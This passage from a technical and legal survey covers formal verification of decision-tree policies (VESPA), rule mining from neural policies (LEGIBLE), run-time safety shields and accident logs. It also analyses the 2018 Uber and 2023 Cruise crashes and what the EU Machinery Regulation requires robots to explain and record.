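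*VESPA* (König, Marton et al., 2026) extends the pole proofs well past ten steps. Its verifier follows boxes of states instead of single states. For example, one box might contain the states in which the person nearest the cart is standing still, 2.5 to 3.5 m away. The threshold at 3 m cuts this box in two. The cart drives at 0.3 m/s in the nearer piece, so after a tenth of a second the distance is between 2.47 and 2.97 m. It drives at 1.5 m/s in the farther piece, which gives a distance of 2.85 to 3.35 m. The verifier then cuts each new box at the thresholds and drops any box that lies inside another with the same action. When the true set of states isn't a box, the verifier uses a slightly larger box that contains the set. This makes a "safe" verdict a proof, but it can also cause false alarms.

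VESPA also uses failures to improve the tree. It traces each unsafe box back through earlier steps to states where the tree might still have recovered, and starts half of the new training episodes there. On the pole task, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, though no tree reached the goal of 200. On the continuous version of Mountain Car, the tree had to get the car to the top within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. In 53 of 60 runs, VESPA turned an unsafe tree into one that provably met this requirement.

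High reward did not reliably predict what the verifier could prove. One pole-balancing tree with a nearly perfect score was provably safe for only 27 steps. It might never drop the pole in practice, because the boxes cover more states than the system can reach, but its score doesn't guarantee that. The tasks are also tiny, with only two to four quantities in each state. Boxes split more often when the tree has more tests and the state has more quantities, and the verifier ran out of memory on some of the pole-balancing proofs.

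### The world inside the proof

VESPA needs an exact, deterministic rule for how each action changes the state. Bastani and colleagues could prove that their tree wins at simplified Pong but not at Atari's version, because they had no model of that version's dynamics. The problem is worse for physical robots. If the warehouse floor is wet and the cart slows half as fast, the proof with the 4 m threshold no longer applies. The proof also doesn't cover someone who steps out from behind a shelf 2 m away, because everyone in the model starts at least 4 m from the cart. It also doesn't cover perception errors, which change d before the rules use it.

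People are the hardest part of the system to model. In *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020) consider it unrealistic to verify a complete system of robot and people. They note that people grow less careful as they get used to a machine, taking shortcuts and leaving less space around it, so an assumption about their behavior that held in the first month may fail in the second year.

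They also see a benefit in having to write the assumptions down, because without the proof people might not notice that safety depends on them. The cart's proof assumes a walking speed of at most 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.2 s, a certain braking rate and correct distances. Knowing this, a supervisor can test the brakes every month, forbid running in the aisles and put mirrors at blind corners.

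### LEGIBLE: finding weaknesses in a neural policy

An engineer can extract readable rules from a neural policy, which has none of its own, and use them as tests. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called LEGIBLE in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*. They applied it to networks that drove a simulated car and to networks that played Pac-Man, a game of eating pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts.

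LEGIBLE runs the network for 600 episodes and mines if-then rules from its choices. Positive rules describe when the network takes an action. Negative rules, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north", describe when it avoids one. LEGIBLE keeps only rules that are right at least 90% of the time and apply in at least 1% of cases.

To generalize a rule, the engineer supplies symmetries of the task. A quarter turn shouldn't matter in a maze, so a rule about a north wall also gives rules for east, south and west walls. On a road, a rule about changing to the left lane gives one about changing to the right lane.

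LEGIBLE enforces one family of related rules while the network plays again. If exactly one positive rule applies, LEGIBLE takes the action that rule prescribes. Otherwise, it blocks the actions that negative rules forbid, and the network picks the best remaining action. A significant rise in reward means that the network had learned to act well in one situation but not in its mirror image.

In one Pac-Man maze, the network had learned not to walk north into a wall when there was no food that way. For other directions, it had learned the rule only with extra conditions. Enforcing the general rule raised its score.

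The table shows how many rule families exposed a weakness, compared with random rules of similar length. The last three columns give the average reward of the original network, the same network guided by the best combination of rules, and a network trained twice as long.

| Task | Weakness found: symmetric rules | Weakness found: random rules | Original reward | With rules | With more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
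| Pac-Man, small maze | 13% | 1% | 1,023.6 | 1,268.9 | 1,018.4 |
| Pac-Man, original maze | 16% | 0% | 1,590.5 | 2,013.6 | 1,552.4 |
| Highway | 5% | 14% | 41.7 | 110.4 | 68.9 |
| Highway, fast version | 12% | 20% | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Merging | 16% | 24% | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 12% | 0% | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 11% | 6% | 361.0 | 777.2 | 499.0 |

The symmetries clearly helped in Pac-Man, where the other four mazes gave similar results. In the highway and merging tasks, random rules found more weaknesses than the symmetries did. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their symmetries may fit those tasks badly, or that the networks had other kinds of faults. The 5% on the highway is also weak evidence, since their significance threshold would let a few useless rule families pass by chance. The gains in reward are more convincing, since the guided network earned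 four times its original reward on the fast highway, far more than extra training achieved.

LEGIBLE is less suited to finding rare dangers. It discards any rule that applies in fewer than 1% of cases, so it would never test a rule about a person within 1 m of the cart, which might apply once in 10,000 steps. It also counts something as a weakness only if fixing it raises the average reward. *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning* (Lopez-Miguel, 2026) describes a further step that trains the rules back into the network.

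### Run-time monitors

LEGIBLE enforces rules learned from the network, whereas a run-time monitor enforces a safety property that engineers chose in advance, checking it while the robot operates. Some monitors respond to a violation by shutting the robot down or switching it to a safe mode. Others, like the outer safety layer described earlier, replace the unsafe command with a safe one, which is called shielding.

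When a neural network drives a cart by proposing a speed ten times a second, a shield could check each proposal. The shield calculates how close a person could be after one more 0.1-second step at that speed, and whether the cart could still brake in time from there. If so, it passes the command on; otherwise it brakes. At 1.5 m/s, with a person walking toward the cart at 1.6 m/s, the shield requires 2.97 m for braking and 0.31 m for the extra step, so it allows full speed at 3.3 m but not at 3.2 m.

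The cart starts each step in a state from which it can brake in time, and the shield permits only commands that keep it in such a state. This proof holds whatever the network outputs, so the engineers need to verify only a few lines of arithmetic instead of thousands of weights. It still relies on the same assumptions about brakes, sensors and walking speed as any other proof, and it suits only robots that can stop safely.

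A shield should record each of the network's commands that it replaces. If it replaces two commands a day in March and 40 a day in June, the network, the sensors or the warehouse has changed, and someone should find out which before there is an accident.

### What an accident log has to hold

An event recorder keeps the data from which investigators reconstruct an accident. European law makes some records mandatory, but a useful log for a robot with readable rules needs at least these:

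| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data and the software's estimates | Did the robot perceive the scene correctly? |
| The rule that fired, and any command that a monitor replaced | Why did it choose this action, and which layer chose it? |
| Commands and measured movement | Did the motors and brakes obey? |
| Versions of the rules, neural networks, maps and settings | Which policy was running? |
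| The operator's actions, and what the screen and alarms showed | What could the operator have known and done? |

All of them need timestamps from the same clock, because a difference of half a second can change whether an alarm appears to have come before or after a person's reaction. Recording the version of the rules matters most when operators can edit them. If the accident happened on Monday and somebody changed a threshold on Tuesday, an engineer who reads the current rules will get the wrong explanation.

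Most of this data takes little storage. Twenty quantities of four bytes each, recorded ten times a second, come to about 69 MB a day. Camera images take far more, so a robot may keep only the last few minutes and save them after a hard stop or an impact. Recording should continue for some time after the robot comes to rest.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving system, with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's logs and an account of its decision logic. The timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how the software classified the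 woman and where it expected her to go.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown | alternately still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
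| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never recognized that she was crossing. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and with them the evidence that she was moving sideways. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only after tracking them continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

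At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency. Another rule then suppressed braking for one second, to give the software time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over. The software did not warn the operator that this delay had begun. After the delay, it calculated that braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision, so it sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

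The operator was supposed to make up for these weaknesses. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log contained no input from her, and phone records showed that she had been streaming a video throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of risk as a contributing factor. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, that system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

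### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi struck her at about 19 mph and stopped. Then it moved forward again about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her underneath.

Cruise (2024) published an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The taxi's software could respond to a collision by making an emergency stop or by moving to the outermost lane before stopping. It misclassified the impact as a side collision, partly because it had tracked the pedestrian's position inaccurately, and this triggered the second response. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabeled on its map, so it kept searching for a place to stop. The software briefly detected the pedestrian's legs but didn't classify or track them. The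 taxi finally stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others.

Cruise's staff first received a 14-second video that ended before the taxi moved again. The full video became available nearly five hours after the crash. An engineer then used technical data to work out what had happened and told colleagues at 3:45 in the morning. Cruise removed confidential details from Exponent's published analysis, including much of the account of the software, so outsiders can't check its conclusions against the decision logic.

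### Which faults could a reader have found?

Some findings in these two cases came from the decision logic and others from records of what the software perceived.

| Finding | Source | Could reading the rules beforehand have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's software kept changing its classification | Perception records | No |
| It discarded past positions at each change | Decision logic | Yes, but the danger depends on how often the class changes |
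| It gave pedestrians no goal of crossing outside a crosswalk | Decision logic | Yes |
| It suppressed braking for one second | Decision logic | Yes |
| It did not brake hard just to soften an impact | Decision logic | Yes |
| Cruise's software mistook a frontal impact for one from the side | Perception records | No |
| It could drive on after hitting a person | Decision logic | Yes |
| Its map had a lane edge labeled wrongly | Map data | No |

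The one-second wait is the easiest rule to find. At the car's speed, it means driving about 19 m toward a person without emergency braking. But the wait alone doesn't explain how severe the impact was. Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. A rough calculation that ignores brake delay suggests that immediate braking under this limit would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. Under the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted afterward, the impact speed would have been about 24 mph. The limit on braking therefore mattered at least as much as the wait, and a reader who looked only at the waiting rule would have missed it.

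Road testing had not revealed these faults, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and operators had occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Testing can miss a fault that appears only when several conditions occur together, in this case an unclear object, a crossing away from a crosswalk and an operator looking down.

Uber's engineers had added the waiting rule to prevent needless hard braking, and they relied on the operator to brake instead. In a proof, this would be an assumption that the operator was watching the road. The assumption was false. Video from the inward-facing camera shows that while the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put her phone. Reading the rules would have revealed how much depended on the operator, and checking video from earlier trips could have shown whether operators were attentive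 enough.

Someone reading Cruise's rules would probably have found the choice between two responses reasonable, since a car bumped from the side shouldn't block traffic. The missing step was to ask what happens if the software picks the wrong response. Fortune (2023) reports that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were in similar cases. With that change, mistaking the direction of impact does much less harm.

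Uber also changed its rules so that the software kept an object's past positions after reclassifying it, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked without waiting. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. That version also classified the woman correctly, so the simulation doesn't show how much the new rules would have achieved with the old perception.

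A fault in a rule is much easier to find after an accident has drawn attention to that rule. In the temporal-logic experiments, people reviewing rules tended to overlook the case in which things go wrong, and a driving system has far more rules than those experiments used. A reviewer can narrow the search by starting with every rule that delays, weakens or ends a stop, and working out what the robot would do if a person were in front of it and the software had classified that person as something else.

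## What European law requires robots to tell their operators

From January 20, 2027, manufacturers who sell robots in the European Union will have to design some of them to tell operators what the robots are about to do and why, and some to record their safety decisions. These duties come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006.

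The Regulation covers most powered machines with moving parts, including factory arms and warehouse carts. It excludes most road vehicles, including robotaxis, as well as many household appliances and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories. Its duties apply to manufacturers, including companies that build robots for their own use.

Annex III contains the safety requirements. They are mandatory, but most apply only if the machine presents the hazard they address. If an objective can't be met given the state of the art, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. Several duties apply only to machines with "self-evolving" behavior or logic, which roughly means machines that learn.

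| Section of Annex III | Duty | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.6(g) | Communicate planned actions to operators | Self-evolving, where relevant |
| 1.2.1 | Prevent dangerous changes to rules and settings; log interventions and safety software versions for five years | All |
| 1.2.1 | Stay within the defined task and space; keep records of safety decisions for one year; allow correction at all times | Self-evolving |
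| 3.2.4 | Give a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view | Autonomous and mobile, where relevant, whether or not they learn |

### Which robots have to say why

Section 1.1.6(g) applies to self-evolving machines designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. They must communicate their planned actions ("such as what it is going to do and why") comprehensibly to operators. They must also respond to people adequately and appropriately, for instance through words or gestures.

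The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reports considerable debate about the term among AI practitioners and lawyers. A cart that keeps learning after delivery clearly qualifies, and the warehouse cart with four fixed rules clearly doesn't. It is harder to say whether the term covers a neural network that engineers train and then freeze before sale.

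The preamble supports arguments both for and against counting a frozen network as self-evolving. European Union lawmakers exempt software from third-party assessment if it can't learn or evolve and only executes certain automated functions, and the manufacturer of a frozen network could claim this exemption. But the lawmakers justify third-party assessment partly by the opacity of self-evolving safety systems and their dependence on data, and a frozen network is also opaque and dependent on data. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Committee for Standardization* (2024) treats self-evolving safety systems as the machinery equivalent of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, and those can include frozen networks. This favors counting frozen networks as self-evolving, although the draft had no official status.

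On either reading, a robot with fixed, readable rules has no duty to give reasons, although it could do so most easily.

The duty appears under ergonomics, which aims to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. It is meant to help people work with the robot, rather than to help auditors. "Operator" includes anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A clerk whose desk is beside the cart's route isn't an operator, so the cart doesn't have to give the clerk reasons, though it must still respond to the clerk appropriately.

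### Changing the rules and recording decisions

Under section 1.2.1, on control systems, the manufacturer of any machine must prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether an operator makes the changes or the machine makes them while learning. For example, the editing software would have to reject the edit that moved the battery rule above the stop rule. An operator could still lower the cart's speed on its route if this created no danger.

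Larger changes can legally make a robot's owner its manufacturer. Suppose a warehouse doubles the cart's top speed, which the manufacturer never planned for, and must therefore connect a new laser scanner to the cart's safety controls. This is a "substantial modification", so the warehouse must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the requirements.

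Every machine must also have a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale. The log must cover five years from each upload.

Self-evolving machines must record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of their software-based safety systems and keep it for a year. On a cart that learns, this would cover the software that brakes for people but probably not the network that chooses a route. The Regulation doesn't specify which data to record. A log of sensor readings and braking commands might be enough, even without a readable reason for any decision.

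The requirement to keep these records does not give operators access to them. Manufacturers must keep them only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. An injured worker would need another legal basis to see them.

The Regulation also requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct a self-evolving machine so that it remains safe. It doesn't prescribe a method, so editing a rule, restoring an earlier version and retraining a network could all count. Retraining may take days, so a manufacturer who relies on it would presumably need a way to keep the robot safe in the meantime, such as stopping it.

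### What a remote supervisor must be able to see

Section 3.2.4 covers autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that can travel and work safely in their area without an operator's constant involvement. It applies whether or not the machine learns, so it includes the four-rule cart if somebody supervises the cart remotely.

The supervisor must receive enough information for a complete and accurate view of the cart's operation, movement and safe positioning. The cart must also alert the supervisor to current or impending situations that are unforeseen or dangerous and require intervention. It must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

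The supervisor can use this function only to stop the cart, start it or move it to a safe position, not to edit its rules. To do any of these, the supervisor must be able to see the cart's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices must be working. The cart must perform its safety functions by itself, so the manufacturer can't rely on the supervisor to brake for people.

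The requirement for an accurate view is hard to meet when perception fails. If the camera network misses a crouching person, a screen that shows only the network's measurements will mislead the supervisor. A live camera image would let them notice the error. An automatic alert might not help, because the cart can't warn about a person it hasn't detected.

Section 3.2.4 doesn't mention reasons. The supervisor of a learning cart might be entitled to them under section 1.1.6(g), but only if a supervisor counts as an operator. That is unclear, because the Regulation defines a driver as "an operator" but a supervisor as "a person", although starting and stopping a cart remotely looks like operating it.

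### Why machinery left the AI Act's main regime

The AI Act has its own requirements for high-risk AI systems, including rules on risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply directly to AI that performs safety functions in certain machines.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, only a few articles of the AI Act now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts and the European Parliament or the Council can block. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

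In the official text, the delegated acts "shall apply by 2 August 2028". The Commission therefore has to adopt the new requirements before that date, early enough to leave time for objections.

The argument for the change is that two laws might regulate the same risk twice. Eurogip, a French organization concerned with occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate conformity assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine. This matters because about 98% of companies in the industry are small or medium-sized, according to the Machinery Regulation's preamble.

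Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, present the European Trade Union Confederation's objection. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that lawmakers have replaced clear requirements with ones not yet written. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on standards developed under the AI Act. But they point out that a standard explains how to meet a legal requirement and can't create a protection that the law lacks. They want the Commission to act well before August 2028.

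The preamble to Regulation 2026/1744 supports their first argument. In it, European Union lawmakers write that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", and they list articles that let manufacturers combine the paperwork. They concede only that applying both laws to machinery "might lead to overlaps".

The argument about a gap before 2028 is weaker, because Regulation 2026/1744 also postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for AI in other products until August 2, 2028. Under that timetable, keeping machinery under those requirements would not have protected workers any sooner. But their protection is now less certain, because if the Commission is late or writes weaker requirements, machinery will lack protections that would otherwise have applied automatically.

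Ståhl and Romani illustrate the danger with a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognize a colleague. The driver brakes just in time, but no record would let the driver or a safety representative find the cause. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by requiring a year of records if the braking system makes the forklift self-evolving. But a frozen network might not count as self-evolving, and the driver and the representative would have no right to see the records anyway. The objection about access to evidence therefore holds even for the rules that apply from January.

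### Does "why" require an interpretable policy?

A manufacturer can probably use a neural policy with separate explanation software, although this is an interpretation of the text, because no official guidance or harmonized standard yet addresses the question. Section 1.1.6(g) regulates what a machine communicates, not how its policy works inside. European Union lawmakers knew that self-evolving safety systems can be opaque, so they required third-party assessment instead of banning them. The AI Act's article on human oversight also refers to tools and methods for interpreting a system's output, and the coming delegated acts must reflect that article.

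The duty concerns planned actions, so the software has to produce its explanation after the robot decides and before it moves. A robot that can only explain what it has already done doesn't meet the duty. The language model that took about 20 seconds to explain a change of route would often be too late. A cart that picks an action ten times a second can't announce each one, but it could announce a change of plan, such as turning off toward the charger.

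The law should be clearer about whether the reason a robot gives has to be true. Section 3.2.4 requires an "accurate" view, but section 1.1.6(g) requires only comprehensible communication. A manufacturer could use this difference to argue that a plausible reason is enough, but the argument is weak because a false reason doesn't tell operators why the robot acts. A false reason can also be dangerous if operators rely on it to decide where to stand, and the manufacturer has to assess such risks.

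Suppose a learning cart is about to slow down. The table applies this reading to four possible messages.

| Message | What lies behind it | Does it probably comply? |
|---|---|---|
| "Slowing down" | Any policy | Doubtful if the reason matters to the operator |
| "Slowing down because a person is ahead" | Separate software correctly identifies the cause | Yes |
| "Slowing down because a person is ahead" | The network is reacting to a shiny floor | No |
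| "0.24y + 0.97ω ≥ 0.60" | The rule that actually fired | No, because few operators would understand it |

European law therefore probably does not require an interpretable policy, and having one is not enough if operators cannot understand its rules. But an interpretable policy does make compliance easier to demonstrate, because a manufacturer with a readable rule list can show that each message comes from the rule that fired. If separate software produced the explanations, the manufacturer would need experiments to show that the stated causes are the real ones.

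### What guidance and standards add

The Commission is preparing a guide to the Machinery Regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that four chapters were available by November 11, 2026. They cover seating, vibrations, overhead power lines, and corruption of software and control systems, but not section 1.1.6(g). The drafting group had not agreed on its text about AI safety functions and was still finalizing its text about autonomous mobile machines.

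The guide won't be binding, even when it is finished. At the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the European Commission confirmed that the guide is purely supportive. National representatives discussing an unclear rule on seat belts warned that courts would follow the legal text over the guide.

If a machine complies with a harmonized standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission formally requested new machinery standards from Europe's standards bodies in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 20.1.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The 2024 draft of that request included standards for self-evolving machines and for the ergonomics of interfaces and communication. In April 2026 the Commission was still reviewing about 670 existing standards and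 planned to restrict their legal effect where they didn't cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety.

In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry representatives warned that companies and authorities might interpret some requirements differently. As of April 2026, the Commission expected no delay to the cybersecurity provisions.

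IEEE 7001, an international transparency standard with separate levels for users and investigators, is more specific than the Regulation about which questions a robot should be able to answer. But its question "why did you just do that?" is about an action the robot has already taken, while section 1.1.6(g) is about its next action. Complying with IEEE 7001 also creates no presumption of conformity under EU law, because harmonized standards must come from a recognized European standards body.

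ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, including limits on contact force and on how close a moving robot may come to a person. A robot can stay within these limits without explaining its actions to an operator, whatever kind of policy controls it.
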